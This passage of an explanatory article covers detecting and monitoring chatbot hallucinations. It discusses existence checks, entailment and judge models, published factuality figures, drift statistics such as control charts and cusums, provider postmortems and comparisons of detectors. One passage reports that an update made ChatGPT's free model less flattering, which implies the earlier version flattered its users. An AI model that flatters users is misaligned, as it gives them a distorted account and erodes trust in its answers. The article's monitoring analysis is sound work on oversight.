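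| Repeats a popular misconception | The same claim | Misses it |
| Quotes a fee from last year's price list | The same fee, because each run retrieves the same list | Misses it |
| Suggests a suitable birthday present | Many different, acceptable suggestions | Raises a false alarm |

Errors that repeat in every answer limit recall. If 800 of the day's 2,000 hallucinations came out the same on every run, a detector that flagged all the others would still have a recall of only 60%. An operator can estimate this share by taking hallucinations that reviewers have already found and asking each question ten more times, with the same model version and documents. If 20 of 50 known hallucinations recur in all ten answers, the detector can't catch about 40% of hallucinations, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%. The 500 extra answers take little compute, but at a 2% base rate, reviewers would have to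 read about 2,500 randomly sampled answers to find 50 hallucinations. The estimate may also be too low, because reviewers may share a misconception that is common enough for the model to repeat every time, and so miss it.

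## How do automated checks against sources and judge models work?

A detector that compares an answer with evidence from outside the model can catch a falsehood even if the model repeats it on every run. The checks that need the least compute look up whether a cited item exists. Entailment models need more compute and test each claim against a supplied document. Judge models usually need the most, because a large language model reads the whole answer and explains its verdict.

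Suppose the shop's returns policy reads, "You may return any item by post within 30 days of delivery. We pay the postage." A customer asks how to return a kettle, and the chatbot replies, "You can return it free of charge within 30 days, by post or at any of our shops," and links to the policy. The chatbot has invented the part about the shops.

### Checking that a cited item exists

An existence check extracts the links, names and file references from an answer and looks each one up in a record of real ones. Slack runs such checks on its assistant, Slackbot. When a response refers to a file, message, person or channel that doesn't exist in the customer's workspace, Slack replaces the reference with a tag such as "Link not found" or "User not found". Slack also advises users who see a tag to review the whole response carefully. A model that invented a link may also have invented what it says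 the link contains.

These checks need no language model and raise few false alarms, although a recently deleted file could cause one. But they cover only items that a program can look up. The link in the kettle answer works, so the answer passes. The Radio France answer about Elon Musk would also have passed, because its link led to a real video, even though the video didn't contain the information. A legal chatbot could check case names against a database of judgments and catch an invented case, but it would miss a real case cited for something the court never decided.

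### Testing each claim against a document

Entailment, which semantic entropy uses to group repeated answers, can also test an answer against a document. An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailed, contradicted or neutral (neither). The program splits the answer into claims and compares each with the document. For the kettle answer, the model might give these probabilities:

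| Claim | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 30 days | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The return is free | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| The customer can return it by post | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The customer can return it at any shop | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

An operator that flags every claim with an entailment probability below 0.5 will catch the invented detail. With a threshold of 0.9, it will also flag the true claim that the return is free, which the model has to infer from "We pay the postage."

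Many small entailment models can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the program divides a long document into passages. It can then give each claim its best score from any passage, and give the answer the score of its weakest claim:

support for the answer = min over claims [ max over passages P(entailed) ]

The support for the kettle answer is 0.04. This rule fails when the evidence for a claim is spread over two passages. If the kettle arrived three weeks ago, "You have nine days left" follows from the delivery record and the 30-day limit together, but neither entails it alone.

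In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe how the software-monitoring company Datadog built its hallucination detector. They consider small judge models promising but say, without giving figures, that these models begin to fail when the document and answer are long and the comparison takes several steps of reasoning. In the SelfCheckGPT tests, a small trained model did as well as a prompted language model at comparing sentences with sampled passages, so operators with short documents have reason to try a small model before paying for a large one.

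### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model follows written instructions, so an operator can change what counts as an error without training a new classifier. Datadog's monitor gives the judge the question, the document and the answer, and uses two model calls followed by ordinary code.

In the first call, the judge lists every disagreement it can find between the document and the answer. It must quote the relevant words from both, which keeps it close to the text and lets the monitor highlight them for the customer. It then labels each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. If the judge finds, after quoting them, that the texts agree, it can retract the disagreement. In the second call, a smaller model puts the findings into a fixed format. Biswas and Vernier separate the two calls because a strict format can interfere with the judge's reasoning. Code then uses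 the formatted findings to determine whether to flag the answer.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Datadog's prompt calls the document "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" so that the judge treats the document as the authority.

For the kettle answer, the judge would copy "by post" from the policy and "or at any of our shops" from the answer. It should class the disagreement as an unsupported claim, because the policy doesn't mention shops. Datadog lets customers flag only contradictions if they are happy for their chatbot to use outside knowledge. A retailer that chose this setting would miss the invented detail.

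Without the policy, a judge would have to rely on what it learned in training, and it might well accept the claim, since many retailers take returns in their shops. A judge with web search could catch the error if it found the shop's current returns page. Search is more useful for general-purpose chatbots, which often answer without any supplied document.

### HalluJudge

In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judge models at the software company Atlassian, where one tool writes comments on the code changes that programmers propose. The researchers call a comment hallucinated if it makes any claim that the changed code does not support. In their example, the tool warned of an SQL injection, an attack through database queries, although the change contained no database query.

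The judge reads the changed code and the comment, then scores the comment from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (unsupported or contradicted). The researchers tried four prompting strategies with two models and reported these F1 scores:

| Strategy | What the prompt adds to the definition and scale | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | An example of each of the five scores | 0.79 | 0.67 |
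| Multi-step reasoning | A sequence of checks to follow before the verdict | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | Separate arguments for and against the comment, a match of each claim to lines of code, and a check of its scope | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The test set contained 143 comments, 32 of which software-engineering researchers had labelled as hallucinated. Two researchers labelled every comment independently, in three rounds, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.84, so the labels are fairly reliable. However, the set is small.

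The best judge reportedly had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85. The paper defines recall as the share of hallucinated comments that the judge caught, but that share can't be 0.85, because catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. All eight published sets of results are consistent with averages of the scores for hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by the number of each. If the researchers calculated them that way, the reported recall is the share of all comments that the judge labelled correctly, and a program that called every comment sound would have a recall of 0.78.

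On that reading, the best judge caught between 18 and 23 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly flagged between 7 and 13 of the 111 sound ones. Its F1 for detecting hallucinations would be between 0.63 and 0.68. If it had the same recall and false positive rate in the running example, only about 11% to 15% of flagged answers would contain a hallucination. With Gemini 3, the tree-of-thoughts prompt labelled only five or six more comments correctly than the direct prompt, too few to show that it is better.

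Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judges' ratings with developers' reactions in production. They collected 2,000 comments over three months and kept the 557 that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The highest agreement score was 0.67, for Gemini 3 with the direct prompt. Developers had liked 69% of the comments that this judge rated sound, and the judge rated 65% of the liked comments sound. The score is the average of these two percentages. It doesn't measure how many of the judge's assessments matched developers' preferences, although the abstract describes it that way.

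The 0.67 is also lower than a simple baseline would score. Developers liked 370 of the 557 comments, or 66%, so a program that called every comment sound would score 66% on one measure and 100% on the other, for an average of 0.83. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 42% of the disliked comments and 35% of the liked ones, so its verdicts were only weakly related to the reactions. A developer may dislike a correct comment for being trivial, so reactions are too indirect a measure of hallucination to prove a judge wrong or confirm its accuracy.

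### What developers measure on realistic traffic

OpenAI uses judge models with web access to estimate how often ChatGPT makes factual errors. A chart from the GPT-5 launch in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives rates for four models that are now old:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
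| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking includes only major errors. The model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, which is roughly one incorrect claim for every three answers. Up to a third of its answers could therefore have contained at least one false claim.

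OpenAI reported 75% agreement between people and the judge for that generation of models, but this figure is hard to apply to the chart. The judge rejected at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so if the validation claims were similar, at least 12% of them must be claims that the judge accepted and people rejected. Yet OpenAI considered the judge better at finding real errors. Either people wrongly rejected many true claims, or the validation set contained a much larger share of suspected errors than ordinary traffic does. In the second case, the 75% figure would be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers.

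Rates from different tests are not comparable either. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it listed GPT-5 Thinking's rates as 1.1% for incorrect claims and 7.3% for answers with a major error. The first is about a quarter of the rate in the earlier chart, and the second is about 1.5 times the earlier rate. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, OpenAI had changed the prompts, the judge or the model version between the two tests.

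OpenAI's newer system cards describe improvements in words and show the actual rates only in charts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, covers three sets of prompts: representative ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

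OpenAI chose these prompts because models are likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the results are not error rates in production. The card's account of the test mentions no human check of the judge. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 2% to 0.8%, a difference that would matter to an operator deciding how many reviewers to hire.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports hallucination results only for conversations that users flagged. It adds a useful measure of whether the new model repeats the error a user reported. A judge could assess this by comparing the new answer with the reported error, without having to find the error itself. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones.

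A later update had the opposite result. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, although it still did better than GPT-5.6 Luna. Answers to OpenAI's health questions were about 12% shorter on average, and shorter answers usually give a model fewer chances to make a mistake, so length is unlikely to explain the increase in errors. An operator should rerun its own checks after an update, even one meant only to change the tone.

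### When the judge lacks independent evidence

A judge model without a source to check against can accept a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure colds, because it learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and judges the answer. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but popular misconceptions are likely to be in its training data too. Web search helps only if the judge gives more weight to reliable pages than to those that repeat the misconception.

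The Atlassian study doesn't show whether judges are lenient towards related models, although it could have tested this. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote the comments, and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges, but the paper doesn't report the results for each writer separately.

A judge model that is given a source document relies less on what it learned in training, but its verdict then depends on whether the document is correct. Biswas and Vernier explicitly assume that it is and treat checking it as a separate problem, so their method would pass an answer copied from an outdated price list.

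An incomplete document causes false alarms. Atlassian's judge receives only the changed code, so it may flag a correct comment about a function elsewhere in the program. An operator could give the judge more of the program, but every check would then cost more. Even with good documents, the operator can't correct the judge's estimated hallucination rate for the judge's mistakes until people label some of the same answers.

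### Cost and delay

In the Atlassian study, a direct check cost about $0.009 with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. The tree-of-thoughts prompt cost $0.005 more with Gemini 3 and $0.007 more with GPT-5.1. The abstract lists an F1 of 0.85 alongside the $0.009 price, but that score came from the tree-of-thoughts prompt, at about $0.014 a check.

At these prices, judging all 100,000 of the day's answers would cost between $400 and $1,400, less than the roughly $1,700 a day estimated earlier for people to read only 400. Biswas and Vernier also prefer judges to repeated sampling because regenerating answers often makes a system five to ten times as expensive to run.

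Long documents would make judging more expensive. The direct checks at Atlassian used about 3,000 input tokens, including the code. At the study's Gemini 3 price of $2 per million input tokens, a 20,000-token document would cost $0.04 to read, or $4,000 a day for the service. Web search can cost even more. At SAFE's 2024 cost of $0.19 per answer, checking would cost the service $19,000 a day.

The study's cost estimates may also be too low. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues counted the tokens in each judge's answer and explanation, but some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers usually charge for those tokens, and generating them takes time.

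The researchers used token counts as a proxy for time and did not report delays in seconds. With Gemini 3, the average output was 89 tokens for the direct prompt and about 507 for the tree of thoughts. If the judge wrote 100 tokens a second, these outputs would take about one and five seconds, plus the time to read the input and do any hidden reasoning. A second call, as in Datadog's design, would add to the wait.

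Most chatbots display their words as they write them, but a judge that checks the complete answer can't start until the chatbot has finished. An operator that wants to block hallucinations must therefore hold back the whole answer until the check is done. It could instead display the answer immediately and send a correction if the judge flags it. This avoids the delay, but the customer may act on the wrong answer before the correction arrives.

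## How can a rise in hallucinations across all traffic be noticed?

If a service gives 100,000 answers a day and its hallucination rate rises from 2% to 3%, the 1,000 extra false answers look much like the usual 2,000. To notice the rise, the operator has to compare whole days or model versions instead of single answers. Xie (2026) argues for this approach in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* and lists the hallucination rate among the series worth monitoring, but the paper is theoretical and presents no data.

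Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. For example, data drift occurs when customers start asking more about tax, and concept drift occurs when the shop shortens its returns period, because the same question now has a different correct answer. According to Xie, a chatbot can also drift because of changes in its model, retrieval system or tools.

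### What an operator can watch

| Daily series | Answers covered | What can move it besides hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate in a random audit sample | 400 | Chance, or reviewers becoming stricter |
| Share of answers a detector flags, or its average score | All | A new detector version, or longer answers |
| User complaints | Those users object to | A news story about chatbot errors |
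| Failed link checks | All answers with links | A website moving its pages |
| Topic mix | All | Everything, since it measures questions and not errors |

The detector's daily count of flagged answers responds fastest. The detector in the running example flags 6,500 answers on a normal day, and that total typically varies by about 80 by chance. If the hallucination rate rose to 3%, it would flag 7,250, so the operator would see the rise within a day. But if the detector's false positive rate rose from 5% to 5.8%, it would also flag about 7,250 answers, with no extra hallucinations. User reports are too few to help much. If users normally send ten valid reports a day, the total has to reach about 20 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

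For topic mix, a common measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, lists as a standard drift test:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose questions about fees and refunds grow from 10% of all questions to 20%. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.08, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1. But if 11% of answers about fees and refunds contain a hallucination and 1% of the others do, as in the earlier sampling example, this shift alone raises the overall rate from 2% to 3%. The PSI doesn't account for how error rates differ between topics, so the operator also needs to know which topics are error-prone.

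### A control chart for the audit sample

A control chart plots a series against a limit that chance alone rarely crosses. For a share p in daily samples of n answers, the usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline hallucination rate of 2% and 400 reviewed answers a day, the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.007, or 4.1%. That is 16.4 answers, so the operator investigates when reviewers find 17 or more hallucinations in a day. If the true rate is still 2%, a false alarm occurs on 0.34% of days, or about once in 300 days. If the rate has risen to 3%, reviewers find 17 or more on about 10% of days, so the operator waits about ten days on average to detect the rise.

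A lower limit shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. If the limit were 15 hallucinations, the operator would notice the rise to 3% after 4.4 days on average but would get a false alarm about every 62 days.

The baseline is an estimate. Twenty days of audits cover 8,000 answers, and 160 hallucinations among them give an interval of about 1.7% to 2.3% for the true rate. If the true rate has been 2.3%, an alarm at 17 will go off about once every 80 days even when the service hasn't changed.

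The chart has no useful lower limit, because three standard deviations below 2% is less than zero. But at a true rate of 2%, a day with no hallucinations should occur only about once in nine years. If such a day occurs, the operator should check whether the reviewers are still reading carefully.

### Cumulative sums

The control chart treats each day separately, so a week of slightly bad days never adds up to an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, carries the excess forward:

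Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10)

Here xₜ is the number of hallucinations reviewers find on day t. The 10 in the formula is halfway between the eight they expect at a rate of 2% and the 12 they expect at 3%. On ordinary days the sum falls back towards zero. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10, a threshold chosen separately from the 10 in the formula.

Suppose reviewers find 11, 13, 9, 14, 12 and 12 hallucinations on six successive days. The cusum is then 1, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 11, which triggers the alarm on the sixth day, although no single day's count came near 17. The average waits for the two charts, with the cusum starting from zero, are as follows.

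| True rate | Control chart, alarm at 17 | Cusum, alarm at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | about 300 days | about 370 days |
| 2.5% | 39 days | 18 days |
| 3% | 10 days | 5.5 days |
| 4% | 2.3 days | 2.3 days |

The cusum is better for small lasting rises but no better for a sudden doubling. *XCHART Statement*, a page in the manual for the statistics program SAS, likewise recommends cusums for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A rise to 3% shifts the daily count by 1.4 standard deviations, and a rise to 4% shifts it by 2.9. For a different sample size or baseline, the operator has to choose both constants again. The manual describes choosing them so that the average time to an alarm is long while the process is on target and short after a shift.

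Automatic labels can shorten the wait further, though perhaps not by much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with labels from a second language model. In a simulation, a question-answering model began receiving harder prompts at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, some 220 steps after that, while the existing method took until about step 530. The new method also kept false alarms below the 15% target.

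### Monitoring with knowledge graphs

Human labels limit how fast any of these charts can respond. Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, propose a system that needs none. A knowledge graph is a network of facts stored as triples, such as (BBC, based in, London). For each batch of news articles, a program with fixed dictionaries and extraction rules builds a baseline graph. The language model under test extracts its own triples from the news, and the system compares the two graphs on three measures:

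- instantiated class ratio: the share of the predefined categories, such as person or organisation, that the graph uses;
- instantiated property ratio: the share of the predefined relations that it uses;
- class instantiation: how the entities are spread over the hierarchy of categories, with deeper categories counting less.

A separate hallucination score is the share of extracted entities that fail a check, for example because they don't appear in the article or don't fit the predefined categories.

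The anomaly score at time t is a weighted sum of the gaps between the graphs, and the alarm threshold moves with its history:

A(t) = Σ weight × |model's measure − baseline's measure|

threshold = μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past anomaly scores, and λ sets the sensitivity. In the first snapshot, for instance, Qwen's three measures were 0.34, 0.37 and 0.14, and the baseline's were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.09. With equal weights, the anomaly score would be 0.46 + 0.55 + 0.05 = 1.06.

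Gupta and colleagues followed nine models (GPT-3.5, Mistral, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Vicuna, Falcon 3 and Qwen) at three points in time. Despite its title, the paper reports no anomaly scores, thresholds or alarms for any of them. Three snapshots provide at most two earlier values for estimating a normal range. Each snapshot also used a different news source, so a difference between snapshots may come from the articles rather than the model.

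The paper's text and table give conflicting hallucination results. The text puts most models' rates at 2% to 8%, but the scores in the table run from 0.28 to 0.95. The text also reports that Mistral's rate dropped to 0.00, but the table lists 0.29. In 24 of the 27 results, at least half the extracted entities count as hallucinated, which may reflect the checking rules more than the models. The paper calls these scores approximations because there was not enough computing power to run the full validation. Nobody confirmed any flagged item as a hallucination, and the paper leaves human audits to future work.

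Even if their results were consistent, the three structural measures would be poor at detecting factual errors. If an article states that Anna works for the BBC and the model extracts that she works for Reuters, the graph's categories and relation stay the same, so none of the three measures changes. If Reuters appears elsewhere in the article, the hallucination score may not change either. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on structure while introducing subtle factual errors.

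With any series, a moving threshold can rise along with the problem it is meant to detect. Suppose the shop recalculates its control limit from the last 30 days of audits. If a rise to 3% goes unnoticed for that long, 3% becomes the new baseline and the limit moves up to 5.6%. An operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline from a period it has judged acceptable and changing it only deliberately.

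### Finding the cause of an alarm

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) treats detecting a problem and analysing its cause as separate stages. Several causes can produce the same alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three that an operator can easily confuse: a silent update by the model's provider, a change in what users ask, and a gradual increase in prompt length that lowers quality. Its example of a silent update is from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4's coding style and the way it followed instructions had changed. According to the paper, no production alarm went off, and they learned of the change from forum posts about a week after it began.

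The most useful check is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which the operator reruns every day under the same settings. If the error rate on these questions rises, the cause can't be a change in what users ask. The questions should be hard. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 100 of 400 wrong, and an update raises errors of every kind by half. The number of wrong answers rises to 150, far above its three-standard-deviation limit of 126. The operator sees the rise the same day, whereas it would take ten days on average to show up in the audit chart.

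A second check uses stored answers. The operator keeps a few hundred old answers and runs the detector on them daily. Their text never changes, so if the scores move, the detector has changed, perhaps because the judge model behind it received an update. Reviewers can likewise relabel some old answers without knowing that they are old. Together the checks separate the main causes:

| What changed | Fixed questions, new answers | Old answers, rescored by the detector | Old answers, relabelled by people |
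|---|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | Same | Same | Same |
| The model or its documents | More errors | Same | Same |
| The detector | Same | Different scores | Same |
| The reviewers' standards | Same | Same | Different labels |

This table assumes the operator grades the fixed questions against a stored answer key. The key needs updating when facts change, or a correct answer about the new returns period will count as an error. An unchanged detector can also raise more false alarms if users' new questions lead to longer answers. The operator can discover this only by having people label fresh samples of live answers.

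If the fixed questions show no change in the system, the operator can compare hallucination rates within each topic. In the fees example, the rates would still be 11% and 1%, so the overall rate must have risen because the mix of topics changed. Customers are still receiving more false answers, and the operator should fix the answers on fees rather than look for a faulty update.

For planned updates, the operator can send part of the traffic to the new version and audit both versions over the same days. Both then receive similar questions, so a difference in their hallucination rates probably comes from the update.

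### Cases from live services

There appears to be no published account of an operator noticing a rise in hallucinations with a control chart on live traffic. In *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, a hospital team monitored software that writes clinical notes and set a limit three standard deviations below the mean, but the limit applied to how often clinicians used the software. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) tracks the use of an assistant at Duke but leaves repeat measurement of its performance out of scope.

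The best-documented cases concern general quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers on 5 August. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests worsened the first bug, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak hour. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

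A chart of all traffic might not have helped much at the start. If a similar fault affected 0.8% of the hypothetical service's answers and caused a hallucination in each of them, the overall rate would rise only to 2.8%. The control chart would then take about 17 days on average to raise an alarm. Reviewers sampling each group of servers separately would find the fault almost at once. Anthropic's remedies included using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems.

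In spring 2026 the company had similar trouble with its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three product changes made in March and April. The changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad decline. One was a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A daily run of single test questions would never have triggered it, so a fixed test set should include long and interrupted conversations. Another change was an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic confirmed its effect by removing lines from the instructions and rerunning a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

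Outsiders have also tried the fixed-set method on Claude Code. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker, prompted by the 2025 postmortem, that runs a fixed set of programming tasks every day and tests whether the results have worsened. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, forum user qwesr123 reported that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month in early 2026. The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so the drop could have come from the model, the software around it or its instructions.

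## Which detectors do best when they are compared?

Most papers that introduce a detector test it on their own choice of questions, models and labels, so scores are hard to compare across papers. Comparative studies run several detectors on the same answers, but rankings still differ between studies, often because the studies use different methods to label answers as hallucinated.

### What happens when the labels change

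Many researchers label answers automatically by comparing each one with a stored reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order and computes an F1 score from the fraction of each text that the series makes up. A common rule is to label an answer as hallucinated if its F1 is below 0.3.

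*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this rule fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so only one of the answer's 12 words matches. The F1 is 0.15, and the rule rejects a correct answer. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with an F1 of 0.5 when the reference is "24 episodes".

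The researchers had people check 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to real Google queries from a set called NQ-Open. They chose the answers to include cases where ROUGE and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. Three volunteers labelled every answer, with a kappa of 0.799. The published precision, recall and agreement figures fit these counts:

| | Flagged, of 70 wrong answers | Flagged, of 130 correct answers |
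|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 |
| Judge model | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE caught nearly all the errors but also rejected most of the correct answers. One passage in the paper says that ROUGE misses many errors, but the paper's table contradicts this. An appendix also describes all 200 answers as disagreements between ROUGE and the judge, although these counts allow for at most 130. Because the sample over-represents disagreements, neither method's error rate applies to ordinary answers, but the judge's 24 false alarms show that its labels are imperfect too.

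The choice of labels changed which detector came out ahead. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open:

| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of hidden states across dimensions) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (variation of hidden states across ten answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

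Semantic entropy moved from last to first. ROUGE tends to label long answers as hallucinations, so any score that rises with length looks like a good detector under ROUGE labels. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, with 4,900 false alarms a day, perplexity would catch about 870 of the day's 2,000 hallucinations at an AUROC of 0.852 but only about 180 at 0.584. This is a 31% drop in AUROC. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score instead of the starting score.

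The effect was much smaller for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy's average score over three sets of questions rose slightly with the judge's labels, from 0.751 to 0.760. So ROUGE labels don't inflate every result, but a reader can't tell from a ROUGE-based score alone whether it is inflated.

Length was still a respectable baseline under the judge's labels. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, length alone had a mean AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. EigenScore had 0.75 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, and semantic entropy had 0.77 and 0.73. The abstract's claim that simple length measures can rival complex detectors holds for EigenScore on Mistral, but semantic entropy did better than length on both models.

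These figures also count refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" doesn't present a false statement as fact. Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting, and these refusals make up about 27% of the responses counted as hallucinations. A refusal may also be easier to detect than an invented date.

### Hallucinations written for the test

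Test sets can also make detection too easy by using hallucinations that a language model wrote on request. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six test sets. In four of the sets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. *PARALLAX* concludes that high scores on such sets mostly reflect how the sets were built.

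The published formula for their wording baseline compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer and gives a single value for the pair, so it is unclear how the baseline ranks one answer above the other. The formula also requires the reference answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The results from the other two test sets are more useful because their prompts don't contain the answers.

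Two classifiers trained on labelled hidden states, SAPLMA and the researchers' own DRIFT, scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. SAPLMA, a 2023 method, uses the last layer's hidden state at the final word, while DRIFT measures how the hidden state changes between four of the upper layers. The two classifiers averaged about 0.88 across twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Every detector trained without hallucination labels scored close to chance.

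No detector did well on RAGTruth, the set of document-based answers with human labels. All 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including the two classifiers.

The good result on HaluBench may depend on artificial errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench's answers as freely generated, but *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists it among the datasets whose false answers were generated on purpose with a language model. The same paper classes RAGTruth as a set of natural outputs. If that classification is right, the classifiers succeeded on artificial errors and failed on natural ones. PCNET's near-perfect scores are open to a similar doubt, because they may come from answers that the tested models didn't write.

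The failure on RAGTruth is also less conclusive than it looks. The researchers ran all 22 detectors only with Llama-3.3-70B, which probably processed stored answers from older models, since human labels exist only for those. They used 500 answers and set aside a fifth for testing, so the test set had about 100 answers, about 31 of them hallucinated. On a test that small, random guessing would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, and a detector that works only weakly could easily score in the same range. In the comparison of 46 uncertainty scores described earlier, word count alone reached 0.75 on RAGTruth for one model.

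Most of the detectors in *PARALLAX* read the model's internal state or compare repeated answers, so the result doesn't apply to methods that check an answer against its source document. Those methods are better suited to this task.

### HalluScan's ranking of six detectors

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions (real Google queries) and 50 from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions). A program labelled the answers by comparing them with the answer keys. Compute here means extra passes through the language model for each answer.

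| Detector | AUROC, all answers together | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own answer) | 0.688 | 5 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among repeated answers) | 0.638 | 5 |
| Entailment model | 0.584 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 5 |
| Judge model | 0.510 | Not stated |
| Retrieved evidence plus entailment model | 0.454 | 0 |

Cherif reversed the scores of the last three detectors after finding that they tended to rate sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. This made the retrieval method's overall result worse, since its AUROC on all answers together would have been 0.546 without the reversal. An operator would need to test a detector on labelled answers to discover that its scores should be reversed.

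A bigger problem is that the three sets of questions had very different hallucination rates: 93% for TruthfulQA, 74% for Natural Questions and 2.5% for ARC-Challenge. A program that gave all TruthfulQA answers a high score, all Natural Questions answers a middling one and all ARC-Challenge answers a low one, without reading any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.91, far above the winner's 0.688. A detector could therefore do well in this ranking by recognising the type of question.

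Within individual datasets, self-evaluation scored 0.71 on TruthfulQA, 0.72 on ARC-Challenge and 0.56 on Natural Questions. Self-consistency scored 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, but that dataset contained only five hallucinated answers. The study's best single result, 0.915 for self-consistency with one model on TruthfulQA, comes from 50 answers, only a few of which were free of hallucinations.

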